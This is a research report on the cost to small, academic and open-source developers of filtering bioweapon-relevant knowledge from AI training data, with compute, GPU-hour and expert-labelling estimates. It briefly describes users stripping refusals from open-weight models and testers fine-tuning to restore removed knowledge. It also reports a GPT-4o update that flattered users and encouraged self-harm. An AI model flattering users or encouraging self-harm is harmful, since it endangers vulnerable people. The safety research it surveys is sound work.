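# Whether hazardous-knowledge filtering is affordable for small and open-source AI developers

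## What does removing hazardous knowledge involve, and who would have to do it?

Removing hazardous knowledge from an AI model means keeping out a narrow body of information, especially information useful for making biological weapons, while preserving the model's other abilities. A developer can remove the relevant documents from the training data, or train the finished model further to suppress what it has learned. Supporters offer this as an alternative to withholding capable models from the public. Opponents answer that only large laboratories have the computing power, labelled data and specialists to do it, and that requiring it by law would shut out small firms, universities and volunteer projects.

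### Where a model's knowledge sits

A language model predicts the next word or word fragment (a token) in a text, using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. During pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the developer feeds the model a very large amount of text and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve its predictions. Predicting the text of a virology paper well requires knowledge of virology, so facts about viruses end up spread across the weights along with everything else the model learns. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage and that developers struggle to remove it afterwards.

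In refusal training, which comes later, the developer shows the model dangerous requests paired with refusals until it usually refuses such requests. A company that hosts the model on its own servers may also add classifiers, small models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Neither measure changes the knowledge stored in the weights, according to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. Kim (2026), in *The Open-Weight Problem*, calls refusal training "behavioral, not epistemic". Skilled users can remove the refusals with moderate effort, and some post the resulting models online for anyone to download.

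A company that hosts its own model can live with this weakness to some extent, because it sees the requests, can close accounts and can withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model in this way, because anyone can download, run and modify the weights. Casper and colleagues contrast GPT-4o with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but the existing copies would still work. An attacker doesn't need much skill either. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a document from the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that one professional team can remove the safeguards and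 republish the model for ordinary users. They conclude that developers have to reduce risk before release, and do much of that work before pretraining.

### Filtering, unlearning and release testing

Data filtering removes documents on the hazardous subject before the model trains on them. A filter usually starts with a blocklist, a list of terms that flag a document for removal or closer review. A classifier can then score the flagged documents, so that the filter keeps a paper on cattle vaccines but removes one on making a virus more transmissible. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues built a filter of this kind for biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Because filtering happens before training, a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter missed too much, and may then have to train again from scratch.

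Unlearning aims to remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained. Typically, the developer collects one set of texts to forget and another to retain, then trains the model to scramble its internal processing of the first set while keeping its processing of the second unchanged. This avoids the expense of a new pretraining run, but a little further training often brings the knowledge back.

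Release testing measures what a model can do before the developer publishes it. Much of the research on biology uses WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of roughly 1,200 harmless questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. An open-weight model's score at release gives only a lower bound on the danger, since anyone who downloads the model can train it further. Tse and colleagues therefore treat adversarial fine-tuning, in which testers try to restore the knowledge the developer removed, as a necessary part of testing before an open-weight release.

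### The proposal and the objection

EleutherAI, a non-profit research laboratory that trains and publishes language models, is the clearest advocate of filtering followed by open release. Its researchers carried out the 2025 study with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's article about the study, argues that a model ignorant of a dangerous subject is unlikely to help an attacker even after the attacker has got past all its refusals.

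This would give developers an alternative to two unattractive choices. AE Studio, a company that works with Anthropic on related methods, says developers must currently either release the full model with its dangerous knowledge or withhold it. Some people would choose to withhold it. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argues that, with today's biodefences, publishing the weights of models capable enough to help with bioweapons would cause a high expected number of deaths, and would do net harm unless it also helped with some larger problem. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is closer to EleutherAI's position. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights, he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, but he wants mandatory tests to establish which of the most capable models qualify.

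Filtering produces one model with one fixed set of abilities, so a developer who also wants a version for vetted virologists that keeps the hazardous knowledge has to pretrain twice. AE Studio and Anthropic have tried to avoid the second run by confining each hazardous subject to its own removable group of weights. They have tested the method on models of up to 5 billion parameters, and Anthropic has not used it in any of its products.

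Mozilla (2024), the organisation behind the Firefox browser, objected to draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on preventing the misuse of AI models. It said the recommended practices would fall disproportionately on every developer outside a handful of very large companies. It asked for requirements tiered by a project's size or impact, and admitted that tiers might add some risk. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's lead adviser on AI, accuses Anthropic of using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic can easily meet (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replies that the company tries to write proposals that slow the leading firms and favour smaller ones. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and also either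 earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Neither Mozilla nor Sacks was talking about filtering in particular. Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, who favours filtering, was more specific. Biderman told Goldman (2025), in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, that public research on filtering is rare because it takes too much money and time for most academic and non-profit groups. This supports the objection less than it seems to, because the research involved pretraining several models, with and without filtering, to compare them. A developer who applies a filter that somebody else has already tested needs to pretrain only the model it was going to build anyway.

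### Four kinds of small developer

In this report, a small developer is a firm, university group or volunteer project with far less money, computing power and specialist staff than the leading laboratories. Small developers differ a good deal in what they control, so a requirement to remove hazardous knowledge would mean different work for different developers.

Some developers pretrain language models from scratch, so they choose every training document and can filter out hazardous ones. EleutherAI, for example, trained each model in its study, with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, which gives about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP for one model, less than a four-hundredth of Anthropic's proposed threshold. If an Nvidia H100, the chip that EleutherAI used, sustains 400 trillion operations a second and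 rents for $2 an hour, the run takes about 16,000 GPU-hours (hours of use of one chip) and costs about $32,000. Both assumptions are rough, and the total leaves out salaries, failed runs and the comparison models. EleutherAI also did not try to match the best models of that size, and it developed its filters on chips that CoreWeave, a cloud company, had donated.

Many more developers probably never pretrain a model and instead adapt published weights. For example, a start-up might download a 6.9-billion-parameter model and train it on 300 million tokens of its own documents. On the same assumptions, this would take about nine GPU-hours and cost less than $20. The start-up cannot filter the pretraining data because pretraining is already finished, but it can pick a base model whose original developer filtered, attempt unlearning, or test its own model. O'Brien and colleagues used up to 300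 million tokens in their adversarial fine-tuning, so a single attack on that scale would need as much computing as the start-up's entire product. At these prices, computing would hardly stop anyone from running such tests, but the expertise needed to choose the attacks and interpret the scores might.

Academic groups often build specialised biological models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes these models as typically open-weight and smaller than the leading language models, which makes them easier to train, share and modify. Wei, Siegel and Henderson observe in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that developers of these models already filter their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data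 Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Evo 2's training data excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and their relatives), and ESM3-open's excluded a large set of viral proteins. Sequence databases generally record which organism an entry came from, so the material to remove should be easier to find in them than in web text.

Budgets in this group vary enormously. Evo 2's largest version has about 40 billion parameters and trained on roughly 9 trillion DNA letters, which would cost about $3 million in computing on the assumptions above. Most university laboratories have far less than that to spend. Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, judged that academic groups could not afford even a managed-access service, in which the developer keeps the weights and controls who may use the model. Rivera objected to filtering for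 its limited effectiveness rather than its cost, arguing that it reduces risk much less than managed access does, especially once the weights are public.

The remaining group publishes datasets, and it also includes EleutherAI, which released the data behind its models. EleutherAI filtered more than 400 million documents in about a day and a half on 80 H100s, which is 2,880 GPU-hours, or a little under $6,000 at $2 an hour. A dataset publisher may never release a model, so a duty that applies to releasing models could fail to cover it. Yet filtering a dataset once can serve every developer who later trains on it.

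### Set-up cost and running cost

These budgets matter because a filter has a one-time set-up cost and a running cost that grows with the number of tokens filtered. The set-up cost covers deciding which subjects count as hazardous, gathering examples labelled by experts, compiling the blocklist, training the classifier and checking its mistakes. The running cost covers passing documents through the finished filter. If S is the set-up cost, r the cost of filtering one token and D the number of tokens, the total is S + rD.

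The cost of running a filter scales roughly with the size of the project, so a developer with a tenth of the data pays a tenth as much. But training compute grows with the number of parameters as well as the number of tokens, while filtering compute grows only with the number of tokens. Filtering the same corpus therefore takes a larger share of the budget for a small model than for a big one.

S does not shrink at all. If building a filter cost $50,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would add 0.05% to the cost of a $100 million training run but more than double the cost of the $32,000 run above. Large companies can also spread the expense over several models, which a volunteer project that runs out of money after training one model cannot do. Goldman reports that OpenAI, in its documentation for gpt-oss, said it had reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and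 nuclear material that it built for GPT-4o.

A heavier burden on small developers need not exclude them. Kahn compares AI firms with restaurants. Chains probably find health and labour rules easier to meet than family businesses do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. How well the comparison applies to filtering depends on how large S is relative to the smallest budgets, and on whether each developer has to pay it separately. EleutherAI published its filtering code, so a project that wants to remove the same biology from English text can start with much of that work already done.

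## How much computing does filtering a training corpus take?

*Deep Ignorance* and a related EleutherAI article give the most detailed public accounts of how much computing a hazard filter takes. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that building their biology filter and running it over the whole corpus took 0.83% as many operations as training one model, which the article rounds to less than 1%. This figure is for a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens, and the percentage would be higher for smaller models. It is also much higher for the same filtering run when measured in hours of chip time instead of operations.

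### How the filter works

The researchers started with biology papers that WMDP-Bio's developers had already sorted into a proxy set, which stands in for hazardous knowledge, and a general set. They had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, extract scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text from 15,231 of the proxy papers. In a second prompt, they asked whether each term, on its own, had to do with biological risk. To remove terms that were also common in general biology, they kept only those for which proxy papers made up at least 40% of the occurrences. The resulting blocklist of 6,178 terms includes specific ones like "canarypox virus" and broad ones like "bioinformatics" that often appear in harmless writing.

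A single match is therefore weak evidence, so the filter acts only on documents that contain two or more of the terms. About 8.4% of the 410 million pretraining documents did, as did 9.4% of the 89 million documents used for annealing (the shorter, later stage of pretraining on more specialised data). The rest went straight into the training set. Matching strings needs only ordinary processors (CPUs), and a developer can split the job across as many as it likes.

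On a labelled test set, the blocklist caught 98% of the proxy documents but also flagged many harmless ones. Only 58% of the documents it flagged belonged to the proxy set, and only 44% when the test included ordinary web pages. The researchers therefore added a second stage, in which a classifier checks each flagged document. They used ModernBERT-Large, which has about 395 million parameters, and trained it on 198,184 labelled documents. It can process 8,192 tokens at a time, so they split longer documents into chunks and removed a document if any chunk scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. A flagged document is therefore kept only if the classifier rates every chunk as almost certainly harmless. This removed about 5% of the annealing documents, whereas a threshold of 0.5 would have removed 2%.

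A developer can also skip the classifier and delete everything the blocklist flags, which saves computing but loses more harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues tried both approaches. The version they describe as most effective used the blocklist alone on the 500 billion pretraining tokens, and both the blocklist and the classifier on the 50 billion annealing tokens. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, that model scored 44.8%, compared with 44.9% for the unfiltered model and 43.2% for a model filtered with the blocklist alone throughout. Using the classifier on the annealing tokens may therefore preserve about 1.6 points on MMLU, though gaps this small between single training runs could partly be chance.

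### Counting operations

The paper's most expensive version uses both stages on the entire corpus. Its costs break down as follows.

| Job | FLOP | Kind of cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelling web pages with Llama 3.3 70B | 4.45 × 10^19 | Set-up |
| Generating synthetic training documents | 1.33 × 10^20 | Set-up |
| Training the ModernBERT classifier | 6.08 × 10^18 | Set-up |
| Classifying flagged pretraining documents | 6.92 × 10^19 | Running |
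| Classifying flagged annealing documents | 7.77 × 10^18 | Running |
| Total, as published | 2.62 × 10^20 | |

Setting up the filter took about 1.84 × 10^20 FLOP, or 70% of the total, nearly all of it to run a large language model that prepared training data for a small one. The labelled papers were all scientific articles, but the same facts can appear on the web in a lecture or an exam. The researchers therefore had a language model write three new versions of each proxy paper in other formats.

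This part of the estimate may be too high. The compute table attributes the synthetic documents to Llama 3.3 70B, but according to the paper's description of the data, Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, did the rewriting. If the smaller model did the work and the table counts compute for the larger one, set-up took closer to 6.6 × 10^19 FLOP, about a third of the published figure. However, the table has no separate line for creating the blocklist. If Llama 3.3 70B processed 10,000 tokens for each of the 15,231 papers, that would add about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. The calculations below use the published numbers.

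Running the filter on 550 billion tokens takes 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 1.4 × 10^8 per token. Without the blocklist, ModernBERT would have to process every token. A model needs roughly two operations per parameter to process a token, so this would take about 7.9 × 10^8 FLOP per token, more than five times as much.

Training the language model took 3.14 × 10^22 FLOP, more than the 2.3 × 10^22 that the rule of thumb gives. That rule allows six operations per parameter per token, two for making a prediction and four for working out how to adjust the weights. O'Brien and colleagues measured 8.32, mainly because they saved memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later.

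With these numbers one can estimate the cost of the same filter for other models:

overhead = (F + cD) / (kND)

Here F is the number of FLOP needed to set up the filter, c is the number of FLOP per token needed to run it, and D is the number of tokens. N is the number of parameters in the language model, and k is the number of training operations per parameter per token. For this study, F is 1.84 × 10^20, c is 1.4 × 10^8 and k is 8.32.

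The formula splits into F/(kND) and c/(kN). The first part shrinks as the training run grows, whether the developer adds parameters or data. The second part doesn't contain D, so adding data doesn't reduce it. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the second part is 1.7%, so the total stays above 1% with this filter however long the model trains. The second part falls to 1% at about 1.7 billion parameters.

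A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens follows a common recipe of 20 tokens per parameter, which *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) uses for models of up to 3 billion parameters. Training this model would take 1.66 × 10^20 FLOP. Setting up the filter alone would take more, so filtering would more than double the project's computing.

The overhead would fall to about 6% if the same model were trained on 550 billion tokens. Many developers of small models now prefer to train on this much data because it makes the finished model better for its size. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the overhead would be about 0.03%, nearly all of it from running the filter. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the share may fall for larger models, and by their figures it falls very steeply.

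The 0.83% overhead also depends on how efficiently the developer trains. A developer with enough memory to avoid the repeated calculations would have a k closer to 6. Training would take less compute but the filter would take the same amount, so the overhead for EleutherAI's model would rise to about 1.2%. A corpus with more biology would also increase the overhead, because more documents would reach the classifier and raise c.

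### What the set-up cost comes to in money

The set-up takes little computing, even with an overhead above 100%. EleutherAI's GPUs averaged 558 trillion operations a second each during training, and at that speed the set-up takes about 92 GPU-hours.

The $2 an hour assumed earlier for an H100 is now low. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a mid-October price of $2.74 in an index of completed rentals and a median of $3.53 across 36 advertised rates. Nebius, a cloud company, raised its on-demand price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. The set-up would cost about $250 at the index price and a little over $400 at Nebius.

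That is optimistic, because generating text usually uses much less of a chip's computing capacity than training does. At a tenth of the speed, the work would take about 920 GPU-hours and cost $2,500. That is more than ten times the cost of training the 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, which would take 83 GPU-hours and cost about $230. A university group could probably afford $2,500, though it might well object to spending so much more on filtering than on training.

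Instead of renting chips, a developer can pay a hosting company by the token to do the labelling and rewriting. The choice matters more than it did, because token prices fell during 2026 while GPU rental prices rose (Phillips, 2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*). In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues had hoped that falling GPU prices would bring more outside researchers into pretraining. Now the part of the filter that a developer can buy by the token is becoming cheaper relative to the part that needs its own chips.

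### Counting hours

The filtering run took 2,880 GPU-hours, and training one model took 15,632. Filtering therefore took 18% as many GPU-hours as training, about 22 times the ratio calculated from operation counts.

Both figures are correct. They differ because the chips did little arithmetic while filtering. The main filtering run used no large language model, so it probably consisted of string matching and classification, without the set-up work. If so, it took about 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP, which the same chips could have done in 38 GPU-hours at their training speed, so they were running at a little over 1% of that speed. About 43 million documents needed classifying, which means each chip classified only about four a second.

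Several things could explain this. String matching runs on CPUs, so if it was done on the same rented machines, their GPUs sat idle in the meantime. A 395-million-parameter classifier is also too small to use an H100 as fully as a 6.9-billion-parameter model does, particularly when the documents vary in length. The researchers trained the classifier in 32-bit arithmetic, which an H100 handles much more slowly than the 16-bit arithmetic they used for the language models. If they also ran the classifier in 32-bit, it would have been slower still. Because the chips were donated, the researchers also had no strong financial reason to tune the code.

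An operation count leaves all of this out, but cloud companies charge as much for an idle chip as for a busy one, so 18% better reflects what a developer would pay on a first attempt. The developer could probably reduce that a lot by running the blocklist on CPUs first and renting GPUs only for the flagged documents. At Nebius's prices, an H100-hour costs as much as 300 hours on one virtual CPU (a rentable share of a processor). If the classifier then ran at a tenth of the training speed, it would need about 380 GPU-hours, or 2.5% of the training run.

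The gap between the two measures matters most for very small models. The table below applies both measures to the cases above, assuming that every model trains as efficiently as EleutherAI's and that filtering runs at the speed EleutherAI achieved. The hours do not include set-up.

| Model and data | Overhead in FLOP | Training, GPU-hours | Filtering run, GPU-hours | Overhead in hours | Filtering run at $2.74 an hour |
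| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 112% | 83 | 105 | 126% | $290 |
| 1 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | 5.7% | 2,280 | 2,880 | 126% | $7,900 |
| 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | 0.83% | 15,632 | 2,880 | 18% | $7,900 |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 0.03% | 4.3 million | 78,500 | 1.8% | $215,000 |

The second row should most worry supporters of filtering. A small developer who trains a 1-billion-parameter model for a long time on a large corpus would pay about $6,200 for training and more than that for filtering at EleutherAI's speed. The more efficient arrangement just described would cut the filtering cost to about $1,000, so the cost depends heavily on whether anyone on the team knows how to run a classifier efficiently.

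Neither measure includes everything filtering requires. O'Brien and colleagues tried two older classifiers, BERT and SciBERT, before settling on ModernBERT, and they also tuned prompts and searched for good thresholds. Those experiments took researchers' time and used computing that the cost table leaves out. Filtering also removes training data. A developer who deletes 8.4% of the documents has to start with a pool about 9% larger to end up with the same number, or train on some documents twice, as EleutherAI did.

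The largest cost in the paper is a $476,000 computing contract, which paid for all the project's pretraining runs. Nearly all of this money went on testing whether filtering works. At the October 2026 index price, the filtering run would cost $7,900, less than 2% of the contract, and one training run would cost about $43,000. Producing the models that EleutherAI released would have taken at least four full pretraining runs and eight annealing runs. Together these would take about 68,000 GPU-hours and cost about $187,000 at the same price. Failed runs, idle time on a reserved cluster and a higher hourly rate could each account for some of the remaining $289,000.

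### Anthropic's filter

There are few other figures to compare with these. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Goldman that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic have the resources for such work but keep the details of their pretraining private, partly for competitive reasons and partly over worries about copyright claims. Anthropic did publish a study, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), in the same month as EleutherAI's. It describes filters for material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and ranks them by how much computing they take, but gives no amounts.

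Of the methods tested, matching the names of hazardous things took the least computing. FastText, which scores a document from its words and pairs of adjacent words, ranked next and takes orders of magnitude less computing than even a small language model. Another method used a small language model, much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, fine-tuned on labelled examples. The method that took the most computing used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's larger models at the time, to judge each document against a written description of what counts as hazardous.

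Sonnet did best on a test set of synthetic documents, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed documents and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) of 0.96. The small model scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues scanned everything with the small model and tried using Sonnet as a second check. The second check made the filtering worse, and a model pretrained on the doubly checked data scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than a model with no filtering. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones on which Sonnet did well. Adding the list of names didn't consistently help either, and they used the small model alone.

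At the chosen threshold, filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss on the tests of general ability. Encouragingly for small developers, the classifier that needed the most compute was not worth using.

The design suits a large company better than a small one, because the classifier reads every document, with no blocklist to narrow them down first. A classifier with 1 billion parameters, a size chosen only for illustration, would need about 2 × 10^9 FLOP per token, 14 times the computation needed to run EleutherAI's filter. This would add 0.3% to the training computation for a language model with 70 billion parameters, 3.5% for EleutherAI's 6.9-billion-parameter model, and 24% for a 1-billion-parameter model.

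### The cost of ordinary cleaning

Before training on web pages, developers extract the text, discard spam and menus, remove duplicates and pick out the better writing, whether or not they also filter for hazards. Gowtham and colleagues measured the CPU-hours this takes per terabyte of input. Their own pipeline, FLUX, needed 47, compared with 296 for the pipeline behind DCLM, the web corpus on which EleutherAI trained, and 301 for FineWeb, another widely used corpus. They were comparing their own product with its rivals, but even the slower pipelines are cheap to run. At Nebius's new price of 1.5 cents per virtual CPU per hour, 300 CPU-hours would cost $4.50 per terabyte, before memory and storage.

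The DCLM pipeline gets about 40 billion usable tokens from one snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, so a corpus of 550 billion tokens needs about 14 snapshots. Recent snapshots each hold roughly 90 terabytes of compressed pages. At that size, cleaning all 14 with DCLM takes about 370,000 CPU-hours and costs $5,500. EleutherAI's filtering run cost $7,900, in the same range as this cleaning, which a corpus of this size needs anyway. FLUX, which keeps more of the text, would reduce the cleaning cost to about $700. Small developers seldom notice the cost of cleaning because they download corpora that others have cleaned, as EleutherAI did with DCLM.

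A team that cleans its own data already has most of the tools it needs to apply a blocklist. Gowtham and colleagues, for example, searched 62 million documents for passages that overlapped with nine benchmarks, so that their models could not memorise the answers. Searching for 6,178 biology terms is a similar job, and a developer could do both in one pass through the data.

The classifier's computing needs are harder to reduce. Gowtham and colleagues report that FastText took 30 minutes to score 100 billion tokens, while a BERT model with 110 million parameters took 1,290 minutes, 43 times as long. ModernBERT-Large is more than three times the size of that BERT model. Replacing it with FastText would eliminate most of the computing needed to run the classifier, but the FastText filters in *FLUX* separate good writing from bad, which is easier than separating a routine virology paper from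 a hazardous one. When Chen and colleagues tested FastText on hazardous material, it performed worse than their small language model. FastText might work better as a middle stage that clears the obviously harmless documents before ModernBERT scores the rest. A filter that removes individual words or passages instead of whole documents would need finer scores than FastText provides, since it gives each text a single score.

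Better data cleaning can also save more computation than a filter uses. A 3-billion-parameter model needed 1.23 × 10^21 FLOP to reach a certain average score when trained on DCLM data, and 8.0 × 10^20 to reach the same score on FLUX data. The saving of about 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP is more than twice the computation needed to build EleutherAI's filter and run it over the 60 billion tokens in that experiment. Small developers who are choosing how to prepare their data could switch to the better-cleaned data, add the filter and still use less computing overall, provided the gain holds up outside the nine benchmarks that Gowtham and colleagues used.

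The largest reduction in computing so far comes from a field where the data is already labeled. *Deep Ignorance* dealt only with text, but in October 2026 *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* tested the approach on protein models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at viral proteins without affecting their performance on other proteins. By the formula above, a filter that uses as much computing as ModernBERT would add nearly 50% to the computing needed to train the smallest of these models. A developer can instead find the viral sequences by looking up the database's organism field, which needs no GPU. Web pages have no such field, so the developer of a text model has to get labels from experts.

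## What does filtering need besides computing?

A filter also needs labelled examples of the text it should remove, and somebody has to decide which texts those are. EleutherAI got both from WMDP, whose developers had already sorted 24,453 papers into the proxy set and 66,360 into the general set. A developer who wants to filter another subject or language starts with much less, and the labels can then easily cost more than the computing.

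### What expert labels cost

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) report in *The WMDP Benchmark* that their test cost more than $200,000 to develop. It has 4,157 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so each one cost about $48. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

It is unclear how much of the money was spent on sorting papers. The proxy set includes the papers that the biology questions were based on, but it has more than fifteen papers per question, so the experts probably didn't read most of them closely. For the general set, Li and colleagues sampled papers from across biology and used keywords to exclude hazardous topics.

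If an expert charging $100 an hour spent five minutes on each paper, labelling all 24,453 would take about 2,040 hours and cost $204,000, nearly five times as much as training EleutherAI's model. Even a set of 2,000 documents, each read by two experts, would cost about $33,000. These rates are guesses, but labelling would still cost more than the computing needed to set up the filter, which is between $250 and $2,500, if the estimates were ten times too high.

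### How far language models can replace the experts

Only a little over a third of the 198,184 documents EleutherAI used to train its classifier came with expert labels from WMDP's developers. About another third were rewritten versions of those documents, and the remaining 30% were web pages labelled by Llama 3.3 70B. O'Brien and colleagues first adjusted Llama's prompt until the model did well on documents whose labels they already knew. A developer who uses expert labels only to check a language model in this way might need a few thousand of them, which would cost closer to $33,000 than to $200,000.

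The language model could make the same mistake repeatedly without anyone noticing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failure as a second check in Chen and colleagues' filter may be an example. Anthropic had similar trouble with a classifier that looks for nuclear weapons material in conversations with Claude. According to *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, real conversations often fall into grey areas that synthetic data captures poorly. The classifier flagged some discussions of current events, and Anthropic recognised them as harmless only after a second system reviewed several flagged conversations together.

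Testing a filter with its own labels hides such mistakes. *DETER* (2026), a study of suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining, used one classifier to select the training data and to divide up part of the test data, and warns that the filter and the test may share blind spots. The study did not vary the classifier's quality, so it cannot show how much false alarms or missed subtopics matter.

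Language models label well when they know much more than the model in training. A small developer can nearly always find a labeller far stronger than anything it could train itself, which the leading laboratories can't do. But a hosted model may have safety classifiers that block requests containing hazardous virology, in which case the developer would have to run an open-weight labeller.

### Other subjects and other languages

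Biology has the most resources available for building filters. For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for terms such as "firewall bypass". They then had Mixtral, an open-weight language model, rate each passage from 0 to 10 for detailed offensive cybersecurity content, and kept those that scored at least 9. Almost any developer could afford to copy this method. But people defending a network need most of the same knowledge as people attacking it, so a filter that works well may make the model much less useful to programmers.

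For chemistry, Li and colleagues wrote test questions but did not try to remove the knowledge, because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities. They describe no set of chemical weapons papers like the one for biology, so a developer would have to assemble one with chemists who could separate weapons chemistry from routine facts about how compounds evaporate or dissolve. Filtering nuclear weapons knowledge is even harder for an outsider, because governments classify much of the detail and the people best qualified to label documents often can't discuss them. Anthropic developed its nuclear classifier in partnership with government, and a volunteer project is unlikely to get the same help.

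EleutherAI's classifier was trained only on English text, and it seems to have misjudged some translation exercises. For example, it removed a set of French translations that mentioned drought monitoring. A developer working in Vietnamese could keep the Latin names of viruses in the blocklist, translate the other terms, and have a language model translate the labelled papers, but would still need someone who reads Vietnamese and knows virology to check the results. Filtering only the English part of a multilingual corpus would probably not be enough, because a model can learn a fact in one language and use it in another.

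### Deciding what counts as hazardous

Li and colleagues divide biology into three levels. The first is general biology, such as the function of mitochondria, which should stay in the model. The second is expert knowledge that someone would need to learn before making a weapon, including much of virology. The third is instructions for making a weapon, which are too dangerous even to put in a public test. WMDP-Bio tests the second level, in the hope that a model without that knowledge would also be unable to help with the third.

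Most of the disagreement will be about the middle level, since many people use this knowledge for good purposes. Gene therapy, for example, depends on viral vectors, which are modified viruses that carry genes into cells. Li and colleagues still put viral vector research on the hazardous side, because they judged that wide public access to it would do little good and might do harm. A company that develops gene therapies would probably draw the line elsewhere. The history of bioweapons programmes was an easier case, because a model can lose that knowledge without becoming much worse at medicine or defence.

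O'Brien and colleagues used performance on WMDP-Bio as their target instead of defining the boundary between hazardous and other knowledge themselves. They say that a developer in a real deployment would have to define it carefully. For a small firm, this may be the hardest expertise to buy. The firm would need biosecurity specialists who know which facts would help an attacker, and ordinary biologists who know which facts their colleagues use every day. A language model can apply a written definition to millions of documents, but somebody has to write the definition and take responsibility for it.

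The material also needs careful handling. Domain experts flagged 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and Li and colleagues kept them private. Two more experts checked every biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and outside lawyers helped assess whether publication complied with US export controls. Researchers must register to access the proxy papers, and EleutherAI withheld the documents that its filter removed. Such collections are useful to attackers as well as developers. O'Brien and colleagues used the proxy papers to build the filter and later to try to teach filtered models the missing biology. A university group that built a more dangerous collection for chemistry or nuclear weapons would therefore have to store it securely and decide whom to trust with it.

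### What the filter throws away

EleutherAI's blocklist catches nearly all the hazardous documents in the test set (high recall), but only around half of the documents it flags are hazardous (its precision).

Precision was probably much lower on the actual pretraining data, because proxy documents made up over a third of the test set but are far rarer on the web. In a sample of about 75,000 web pages that the blocklist had flagged, Llama labelled only 11% as proxy documents. The blocklist alone removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million. If Llama's labels were correct and the sample was typical, about 30 million of these were harmless. Adding the classifier at its loosest setting reduced the share of documents removed to 0.94%.

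Some of the filters' mistakes are easy to spot. O'Brien and colleagues published a random sample of the annealing documents that the blocklist and classifier together removed. It includes a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave, an article on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a question about software copy protection. They say their filters probably have high false-positive rates, but they did not measure the rate on the real training data because labelling enough of it would have been too hard.

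Scores on general benchmarks hardly change. The table gives the results for the unfiltered model and four combinations of filters. "Both" means the blocklist followed by the classifier. The completion version of WMDP-Bio doesn't show the model the possible answers, which makes guessing harder.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, completion | Average of four general tests |
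| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Both | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both | Both | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Both | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

Three of the four filtered models have a higher general average than the unfiltered one, but I would not read this as a benefit of filtering.

Most of the difference comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where scores range from 47% to 54%. Without it, all five models average between 58% and 59%.

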